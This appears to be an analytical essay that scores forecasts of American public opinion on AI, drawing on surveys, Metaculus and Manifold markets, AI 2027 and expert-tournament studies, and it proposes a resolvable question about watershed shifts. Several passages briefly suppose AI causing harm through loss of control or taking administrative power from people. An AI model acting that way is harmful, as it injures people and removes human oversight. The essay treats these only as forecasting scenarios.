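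Respondents could add a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, and 111 gave valid ones for this question. The result fell within 73% of those ranges, so many forecasters had allowed for a figure this low even though they thought a higher one more likely. However, because all 111 ranges were for the same result, they amount to one test of the group, not 111 separate tests.

### Right about the technology, wrong about the public

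The survey also asked about five benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for measuring AI's abilities, and about the revenue of three AI companies. The last column of the table shows the change that the median forecaster expected as a percentage of the change that occurred, so 100% would be a perfect forecast.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result | Expected change as a share of actual change |
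|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
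| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | about 660% |

The near-perfect forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result and the median afterwards was about 10% above it, so pooling the two groups cancelled much of the error.

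Revenue was the other large miss. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the starting figure given to respondents was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. But many assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have been too low even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, since tripling it gives only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the true value.

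AI's abilities grew about as fast as the forecasters expected, and its sales grew much faster, so slow progress doesn't explain their error about the public. They overestimated how strongly the public would respond to a given amount of progress.

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on real-world effects partly because they have less good data to extrapolate from. This explanation is weaker for this question than for most. Gallup's ten monthly results from March to December 2024 averaged 0.45%, and the obvious extrapolation was another year of similar results.

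The forecasters would have looked more accurate on a different measure of salience. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, scored her own answers and judged herself "somewhat too bullish on public salience". But she calls Gallup's percentage an awkward measure and would rather track AI's median rank among the issues people care about. Blue Rose Research (2026) published a similar ranking in January, based on online surveys of 8,559 people. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. On that measure, forecasters who expected attention to grow were right about the direction, though an issue ranked 29th will not decide many votes.

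### Smaller groups on the same question

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus came closer when they forecast the same figure, in *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*. On one copy of the page, four forecasters had a median of 1.35%. They put the middle half of the probability between 0.79% and 2.94%, so they gave a result as low as 0.625% less than a one-in-four chance. A later copy gives 1.15%. In February 2025, ten people answering on Metaculus for a Harvard student group on AI safety arrived at 1.24%.

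All three estimates were closer to the truth than the survey's 2%, with errors of between 0.5 and 0.7 points, but they were all too high and less accurate than assuming no change. At least one group, Harvard's, had the advantage of forecasting a few weeks after the survey's respondents. About fourteen people could also easily have done better than the survey by chance.

Manifold, a prediction market where people trade mainly with play money, hosted the question *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most important problem*, with the possible results split into seven bands. The correct band, 0.51% to 1%, was given an 18% chance, compared with 14% if all seven had been equally likely. The market put the chance of a figure above 1% at 51%, and of one above 10% at 8%. Only three people seem to have traded, so these probabilities may largely reflect the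 market's starting values.

### Markets on whether opinion would improve

In Gallup's annual survey with Bentley University, the share of respondents who said AI does more good than harm was 10% in 2023 and 13% in 2024. The Manifold market *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2025, according to Gallup?* would resolve yes only if that share reached 14% in 2025, but the share fell to 12%.

The probability on Manifold was 44% in May 2025, after eight people had traded. By September it was 20%, with eighteen traders, according to a later copy of the page. Gallup published the result that month, so the May forecast is the better test of foresight.

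Chance had a large effect on this question's outcome, which depended on a rise of a single point. If Gallup had interviewed 3,000 people in each year, the margin of error on the change would have been about 1.7 points before weighting. The question also left out people who thought AI did more harm. Their share was 31% in both 2024 and 2025, so opinion hardly moved that year in either direction. A price close to 50% would have been defensible, and traders who sold at 44% may have been lucky.

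Opinion moved further in 2026. Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* stood at 33%, with twelve traders, and required the share answering "more good" to be at least 13%. Its rules mistakenly describe 13% as an improvement on 2024, when the share was already 13%. The mistake did not matter because Gallup's figure dropped to 9% as hostility to AI rose.

Other markets involved much larger changes. Manifold's *Will Americans believe AI does more good than harm in 2025* would resolve yes if "more good" outnumbered "more harm", which required overcoming an 18-point deficit. It stood at 15% in September 2025, and the equivalent market for 2026 stood at 14%. A further set covered whether 1%, 2% or 5% of Americans would name technology as the most important problem before the end of 2025.

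The table gives the Brier score for each price (lower is better). The outcomes follow from Gallup's published figures.

| Market | Price | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "More good" rises in 2025 | 44% in May, 20% in September | No | 0.19, then 0.04 |
| "More good" outnumbers "more harm" in 2025 | 15% | No | 0.02 |
| "More good" rises in 2026 | 33% | No | 0.11 |
| "More good" outnumbers "more harm" in 2026 | 14% | No | 0.02 |
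| 1% name technology before the end of 2025 | 53% or 22%, on different occasions | Yes, if a rounded 1% counts | 0.22 or 0.61 |
| 2% name technology before the end of 2025 | 12% | No | 0.01 |
| 5% name technology before the end of 2025 | 11% | No | 0.01 |

Most of these scores are good, but six of the seven markets asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. With the September price for the first market, the seven scores average 0.06 or 0.12, depending on the price used for the 1% question. A forecast of 10% on every question would also have averaged 0.12. Whether the traders beat that forecast therefore depends on one market, whose outcome depended on Gallup's December 2025 figure rounding up to 1%.

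The prices were not always coherent. One Manifold listing gave technology a 12% chance of reaching 2% and an 11% chance of reaching 5%, which implies that if it reached 2%, it would almost certainly reach 5% too. The more likely explanation is that nobody had bothered to correct the prices because the only reward was play money, but someone who believes in watershed events could defend them by arguing that the figure would either stay put or jump.

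### A market on a warning shot

Manifold's *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* is about how AI laboratories respond to an event, so it doesn't directly test whether forecasters see a turning point in public opinion coming. For the question to resolve yes, one event had to make at least two of six organisations sharply change direction and put much more effort into keeping AI aligned with its developers' intentions. The six are OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta's AI research arm, Google, Microsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Google owns DeepMind, so on a literal reading a change at one company could count twice.

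The Manifold price was 16% in April 2025, according to an early copy of the page, and 18% that December. If the risk had been spread evenly over the eighteen months from April, the price would have fallen to about 9% by December as the time remaining shrank. Traders may have become twice as worried, but their number rose only from 67 to 69 in those eight months, so the price may simply have been out of date.

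The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the obvious candidate, and several leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September. But the rules exclude changes that build up from several smaller incidents, and one laboratory after another disclosed problems that summer. Anthropic is also not on the list. The person who wrote the question reserved the right to judge doubtful cases. Traders had already argued about OpenAI's eight-month wait before releasing GPT-4, which one commenter suggested might qualify and another said only continued a gradual trend.

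A price of 18% scores 0.03 if the answer is no and 0.67 if it is yes. Neither answer would measure public opinion, because the two laboratories could have changed course in response to an experiment that no voter had heard of, or carried on after a disaster turned the public against AI.

### AI 2027 and the public's reaction

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over the work of AI research in 2027 and becoming far more capable than people. It nevertheless predicts a limited public response to AI that can hack on its own. It forecasts that only 4% of Americans will name AI in Gallup's most-important-problem poll in 2027.

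They reasoned that the most frightening abilities would stay secret, and that Gallup's figure is hard to move even for problems that worry many people. They pointed out that climate change had just scored 1%, and doubted that an autonomous hacker would cause more than four times as much concern.

Critics disagreed with the scenario in opposite directions. Philip, who presents the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought it underestimated public discontent with such hackers. Max Harms thought the public would not take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and that AI companies would be more popular than in the scenario.

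The break-in at Hugging Face has already tested part of this argument. It became public, so secrecy can't explain the muted response, but the difficulty of moving Gallup's figure can. Fewer than 0.5% of people named technology in Gallup's May, June and July polls, and 1% did in August and September, a difference that rounding could explain. So far the polls support the authors and Harms over Philip.

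Forecasts of AI companies' popularity are harder to check. The AI Futures Project put OpenAI's net approval (approval minus disapproval) at −24 points in April 2025 and expected it to get worse as people lost jobs. The nearest later evidence is about business in general. Gallup found that the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. This drop fits the AI Futures Project's expectation better than Harms's, but trust was still slightly higher than in 2023 and 2024, and someone can distrust an employer's use of AI while liking ChatGPT.

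The scenario predicts that in late 2026 many people will fear that the next AI systems will take their jobs, and 10,000 people will protest against AI in Washington. The prediction about jobs was safe, because most Americans already expected job losses when the scenario came out. The protest prediction is precise enough to check but has little bearing on national opinion, because 10,000 people is about one in 26,000 American adults, and a crowd that size could gather without any change in the polls.

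The scenario's timing creates another difficulty. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put AI's measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. If Gallup's figure is still 1% at the end of 2027, the project could fairly say that the AI it expected the public to react to did not yet exist.

### Do experts predict opinion better?

The forecasters were AI enthusiasts, not experts on the public, but two large studies outside AI suggest that experts would not have done much better.

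*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann et al., 2023) reports on two forecasting tournaments for social scientists. Teams received past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main American parties, and racial and gender bias, and forecast monthly values over a year. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. In the second, six months later, 120 teams made 546 forecasts with newer data.

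On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules, which were to forecast the historical average, extend a straight line through past results, or repeat the latest value (a random walk). They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Scientists were more accurate if they had expertise in the particular subject, worked across disciplines, used simple models and relied on past data.

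In the AI 2025 survey, too, the latest value was a more accurate forecast than the median forecaster's, even though the organisers had shown respondents the past data.

The second study matters for campaigners who want to prepare the public for an AI accident, because they have to guess which arguments will persuade people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), David Broockman and colleagues measured the effects of many political messages in survey experiments, then asked people who work in politics to predict those effects. The practitioners did barely better than chance. Ordinary people did worse, but mostly because they overestimated the messages' effects. After the researchers adjusted for that, the practitioners had no meaningful advantage.

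This weakens any claim that experienced campaigners know how the public will interpret an accident. Preparation may still be useful, because campaigners who can't guess which message works can test several and keep the best. Trippenbach and colleagues did something similar by asking Americans to compare 18 messages about AI, although people's opinion of a message is a poorer guide to whether it works than a measured change in their views.

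The ordinary people in Broockman's study, the AI 2025 forecasters and many of the commentators who predicted the effects of *The Day After* all expected opinion to move more than it did. They may have imagined someone giving the message, the film or the news their full attention, when most people give it little.

### How much a few results can show

Forecasts of the technology share have been scored for only one full year. Even if forecasters had no bias, the result would fall below their median half the time, so one overestimate is weak evidence that they always expect too much. Five overestimates in a row on unrelated questions would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The survey, the Metaculus estimates and the Manifold bands all forecast the same number, so together they provide much weaker evidence than five unrelated questions would.

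The size of the miss is more informative than its direction, because an error of 1.4 points on a figure that had never risen above 1% is hard to attribute to an unlucky poll. It is therefore reasonable to ask anyone who forecasts a steep rise in AI's salience why the next year will differ from the last.

But a good score for predicting no change can also mislead. Suppose the share naming AI as the top problem stays at 0.5% for 49 quarters and jumps to 46% in one, as terrorism did after the attacks of September 2001. A forecaster who always answers 0.5% has an average error of 0.9 points, compared with 2.4 points for one who always answers 2%. The first forecaster scores better but gives no warning of the jump. In ordinary years, people can score well by ignoring the chance of a large shift, so a much longer record would be needed to tell whether anyone can predict one.

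Probabilities would help more than single figures. If one forecaster gave a 3% chance each year of a jump of ten points or more and another gave 20%, the second would look much worse after a decade without a jump. Conditional forecasts would help even more, because the dispute is about what follows an event. None of the opinion forecasts scored so far estimated how far the polls would move if an AI system killed people, emptied bank accounts or broke into another company. The break-in at Hugging Face could have settled such a question within months if anyone had asked it beforehand.

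## What forecasters expect now

Most open forecasts predict that AI will matter far more to Americans by 2028 than it does today, and one implies a larger rise in salience than any AI event has produced so far. Almost none specify what would cause the change. Conditional forecasts could fill that gap, but those published so far cover the risk of catastrophe, not the public's reaction.

### The share who will name AI in January 2028

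The boldest forecast is on Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), a question about the share of Americans who will name AI or technology as the country's most important problem in January 2028. In the late summer or early autumn of 2025, the estimate was 19.3%, from 136 forecasters. By July 2026 it was 11.7%, from 96. Some of the drop may have come from no longer counting forecasters who had given high figures, rather than from forecasters changing their minds.

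Gallup's figure for technology was 1% in September 2026, so even 11.7% would mean nearly twelve times as many people naming it sixteen months later. In Gallup's July poll, only the government (28%) and immigration (12%) scored higher than 11.7%. Forecasters expect AI to worry more people than did the war in the Middle East, which peaked at 8% in Gallup's April poll and was back at 7% in September.

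A forecaster whose median is 11.7% must think a large rise is about as likely as not, whether it comes from one event or from something gradual such as job losses. A small chance of a shocking event can't explain this estimate, because it would raise her mean but barely change her median.

The reasons forecasters gave on Metaculus are good, and they all point to a lower number. They noted that the public is focused on the economy, immigration and the government, and that technology had stayed below 0.5% despite three years of rapid progress in AI. Even the biggest issues get modest scores, although people may name several. Anyone who accepted all these reasons would probably forecast well below 11.7%.

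Other forecasts are lower. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gave a median of 2% for December 2026, with a one-in-five chance of a figure below 1% and the same chance of one above 7%. Her range extends much further above the median than below it, which makes sense if the figure usually changes little but occasionally jumps. The scenario *AI 2027* puts the share naming AI at 4% in 2027.

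In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast was about three times the actual result. Dividing Metaculus's July estimate of 11.7% by three gives just under 4%, close to the figure in *AI 2027*. One past error is a weak basis for a correction, but it suggests treating 11.7% as a high estimate.

### Attitudes at the end of 2026

A second survey, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, invited people to submit predictions of benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion by 25 January. The public opinion question uses YouGov polls and subtracts the share of people who say AI's drawbacks to society greatly or somewhat outweigh its benefits from the share who say the reverse. The last result before the survey was −11 points.

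Manifold hosts the same question as a market, *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*. In April 2026, after 63 people had traded, the market gave these chances for the last YouGov poll of the year.

| Net score | Chance |
|---|---|
| Below −30 | 11% |
| −30 to −20 | 23% |
| −20 to −10 | 27% |
| −10 to 0 | 25% |
| 0 or above | 15% |

The median forecast is about −14, so traders expected opinion to worsen slightly. They saw a roughly one-in-three chance that the score would fall by about ten points, to below −20. Only five people in every hundred switching sides would be enough for a fall that large, because each of them is subtracted from one side and added to the other.

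The rules also allow two wordings, one about benefits and drawbacks and one about positive and negative effects on society, so a switch between them could produce a false result.

Cotra made a similar forecast from a different starting point. The pollster David Shor had found optimists about AI ahead of pessimists by 4.4 points, with 24% unsure. Cotra expected the gap to be +4 at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of −10 or worse. In Gallup's 2026 survey the gap was −30, with 9% saying AI does more good than harm and 39% saying the opposite. The starting points of +4, −11 and −30 differ by more than any change these forecasters thought likely, so a forecast of "opinion on AI" means little unless the forecaster names the poll.

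### AI as an election issue in 2028

Manifold's traders have become more confident that AI will be a major political issue. Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* ranks issues by the share of people who tell Gallup that each is extremely or very important to their vote. It had 27 traders in September 2024 and 56 by April 2026. The table also uses Manifold's *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*, which had about 2,600 traders in March 2026, and AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a list of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts updated on 26 June.

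| AI in 2028 | September 2024 | December 2025 | March or April 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among voters' top five issues | 51% | 58% | 73% | 68% |
| Among voters' top three issues | – | 50% | 52% | 80% |
| At least as big a political issue as abortion | 53% | – | 82% | – |
| At least as high as abortion on Gallup's most-important-problem question | – | – | 75% | – |

The June figures can't both be right if the two questions use the same measure, because any issue in the top three is also in the top five. Either the measures differ or few people compared the two prices.

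The condition in the last row is much easier to meet than it appears. Between January and July 2026, abortion never rose above 1% on Gallup's question. Technology was ahead in April, with 1% to abortion's less than 0.5%, but behind again in May. With percentages this small, a handful of telephone interviews could decide the outcome of that market in 2028.

By contrast, the question about AI as a political issue depends on its author's judgement of election talk, interest-group money and political conversation. AI could meet that test without many voters caring about it, for example if AI companies and their opponents spend heavily in 2028. The market could then pay out even if one trader is right that AI, unlike abortion, has no single-issue voters.

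Politicians and donors can make AI prominent long before voters name it unprompted, which may explain why prices on AI as a political issue rose while the Metaculus estimate of the Gallup share fell.

A market on the 2026 midterms shows how loosely such questions can be settled. In March, 20 traders on Manifold's *8. AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms* put the chance at 63%, and in June the chance was 61% on AI Digest's list. How the question resolves depends on what the *Forbes* columnist Rob Toews says when he reviews his own predictions. He could cite the exit polls on data centres to say yes, or AI's low rank on Pew's list of issues to say no.

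### An event that dominates the news

The Manifold market *When will an AI-related event dominate the mainstream news cycle* comes closer to forecasting a watershed. To count, a story about what an AI has done or can do must lead the news at two or more major outlets for three days running. New laws, product launches and warnings by chief executives don't count. In April 2026, the market's 17 traders gave a 21% chance that the first such story would come in 2026 and a 40% chance that it would come in 2027.

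The figure for 2026 had been 44% in October 2025, in an earlier version of Manifold's market with 16 traders, and 39% in February, when Manifold listed 11 traders. The raw prices exaggerate the decline during the spring. Only one year can be the first, so the prices for all years should add up to 100%, but in February they added up to 148%. Scaled down to 100%, the chance for 2026 fell only from 26% to 20%, about what one would expect after two uneventful months.

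The break-in at Hugging Face came three months after the April reading and is an obvious candidate. However, most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of it, which suggests it did not lead the news for three days.

Even a clear yes would show only that people had a chance to notice the event. A story about an AI winning a literary prize could count, and readers might be amused, impressed or annoyed by it.

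### What a warning shot does to forecasters' own estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, every month. The first three rounds, in 2025, were mainly about AI's progress and adoption. The headline result closest to public opinion was a median forecast that 15% of adults will use AI daily for companionship or emotional support by 2030, up from 6%. This is a forecast of behavior rather than opinion, since people can rely on a product they distrust.

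The institute also studied conditional forecasts in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, exchanged arguments and looked for "cruxes". These were questions, usually to be settled by 2030, whose answers would most change the participants' estimates of the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

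Neither group changed its estimate much after eight weeks of argument. The worried group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

An example from Rosenberg and colleagues shows how a single event can push two people in opposite directions. Both people think a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. One starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe, which would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The other starts at 1% and would go to 3.37% or 0.41%. Their estimates are consistent, because weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives back the starting figure:

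$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would make them more worried. The institute also asked about escalating warning shots, in which AI kills many people or does great damage. The worried group would lower its estimate of the risk of catastrophe after those, apparently because it expected society to respond. A warning shot could therefore bring the two groups closer together even if they disagreed about what it meant.

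Conditional trees extend this method to several events. A tree starts from a distant outcome, such as AI causing human extinction. Experts propose earlier events that would change their estimate of it, and each event splits the tree into a "yes" branch and a "no" branch. Forecasters estimate the chance of each event and the chance of the final outcome on each branch. In the institute's case study on AI, one event was a warning shot in which AI took administrative power away from people without necessarily killing anyone. Escalating warning shots had lowered the worried group's estimates, but this event did not lower the experts' estimates. The difference may be due to chance, since only four to six experts forecast each event, or the experts may have thought such a loss of power would be hard to reverse.

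These figures show what a few well-informed people would believe about extinction after a warning shot, not how they expect the public to react. The worried group's lower risk estimate assumes that somebody would respond to the event, but no participant had to forecast how many points a poll would move, how quickly or for how long. If the public ignored the event, a participant who had expected to become less worried might become more worried instead.

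### Multiplying the chances

Forecasters can roughly estimate the chance of a turning point in attitudes to AI from the probabilities of five steps, each conditional on the ones before it: an AI causes serious harm within a given year, most adults hear about it, most of those who hear about it blame AI, the share who call AI harmful rises by at least 10 percentage points within two months, and the rise is still there six months later.

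AI Digest's June list gives a starting point for the first step. It put the chance that AI would cause over $100 million in damage through loss of control by December 2026 at 21%. If the risk were the same in each half-year, the chance over a full year would be about 38%, or roughly 40%. The other numbers here are guesses, informed loosely by how often past shocks were noticed and how quickly their effects faded. With central values for all five steps, the result is

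$$0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.0096$$

or about 1% a year. The last column of the table shows how that figure changes when one step takes its low or high value and the rest stay the same.

| Step | Central value | Plausible range | Chance of a watershed in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes serious harm | 40% | 20–80% | 0.5–1.9% |
| Most adults hear about it | 50% | 25–75% | 0.5–1.4% |
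| Most of them blame AI | 60% | 40–80% | 0.6–1.3% |
| Attitudes shift by 10 points | 20% | 5–50% | 0.2–2.4% |
| The shift lasts six months | 40% | 20–70% | 0.5–1.7% |

Doubling any one of the five numbers doubles the answer, so the most uncertain number matters most. That is the size of the shift in public opinion, where the low and high values differ by a factor of ten. Better evidence of how people respond to an accident caused by AI would help more than better forecasts of whether one will happen. Campaigners who try to prepare the public are trying to influence the size of the shift and how people assign blame.

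One weakness of the calculation is that it treats all harmful events alike. Suppose there is a 35% chance of a modest incident, such as an expensive system failure, and a 5% chance of one that kills many people. The modest incident might have chances of 40%, 50%, 5% and 30% at the later steps, and the deadly one 95%, 90%, 60% and 60%. The modest incident then adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a watershed, and the deadly one adds 1.5. The total rises to 1.6%, and over nine-tenths of it comes from the deadly incident, so a forecaster who pictured an average accident would miss most of the risk.

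A yearly chance of 1% to 1.6% adds up to a 5% to 8% chance over five years. This covers only shifts in public opinion that follow a single harmful event, and excludes the gradual rise in hostility that polls found before July 2026.

These guesses are hard to reconcile with the Metaculus estimate. Salience changes more easily than attitudes, but the first three steps alone have a combined chance of 12% a year. Even if every event that got that far permanently raised the share naming AI above 11.7%, the chance of one in 2027 would be far too low to make that result as likely as not. Anyone who accepts the Metaculus figure must expect serious AI accidents to be more common and better known than these guesses imply, or expect job losses or politics to cause most of the increase.

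### A question that would settle it

A forecasting question about a watershed has to specify the event, the poll, the size of the shift and how long it must last. One version would be: "Suppose a single incident in 2028, with an AI system as a main cause, kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. Will the share of American adults who say AI does more harm than good be at least 10 points above its previous trend both two months and twelve months after the first news reports?"

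It would need these rules:

1. The first incident that qualifies counts. At least two of the news agencies AP, Reuters and AFP must report within 60 days that an AI system's actions were a main cause. The public doesn't have to agree, because whether people blame AI is part of what forecasters are trying to predict.
2. One pollster must put the same question, with the same answer choices, to at least 2,000 adults every month from January 2027. Each month needs a new random sample, and the pollster must publish its weights.
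3. The previous trend is a straight line through the twelve monthly polls before the incident, extended forward. If the line puts the share at 47% after two months and 57% after twelve, the polls must show at least 57% and then 67%.
4. A reading six months after the incident gives a provisional answer. The twelve-month reading settles the question.

Following the second rule would cost money, because no existing series quite meets it. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI is rare, and the two YouGov series it relies on come out only twice a year. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the same core questions to about 1,300 adults in February and March and again in June and July. That design is good for following a trend, but any effect of a late-March accident on opinion would have had almost three months to fade before the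 next interviews.

The third rule matters because hostility to AI has risen by as much as a percentage point a month on some questions. At that rate it would rise 12 points in a year without any accident, so a jump that had disappeared completely would look permanent if the pollster only compared the share before the accident with the share a year later. The rule requires a full year of polls because the trend is uncertain. With samples of 2,000 and typical weighting, a trend line fitted to six monthly polls could be off by about ten points when extended a year ahead, compared with about four points for a line fitted to twelve.

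A companion question should cover salience, using Gallup's monthly figure and a threshold of perhaps 5 points. If Gallup creates a separate category for AI, Manifold's question on the same figure for 2025 sensibly adds it to the technology category, as long as the two don't count the same people twice. But it uses a four-month average, which would hide a brief jump. A share of 9% in one month and 1% in the other three averages 3%. The companion question should use single months and, like the main one, check again after a year.

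Forecasters should also estimate the chance that a qualifying incident happens in 2028, and the chance of a shift of the same size that year if none does. At least one of the two conditional forecasts could then be scored whatever happened, and the gap between them would show how much each forecaster expected an incident to change the chance of such a shift.
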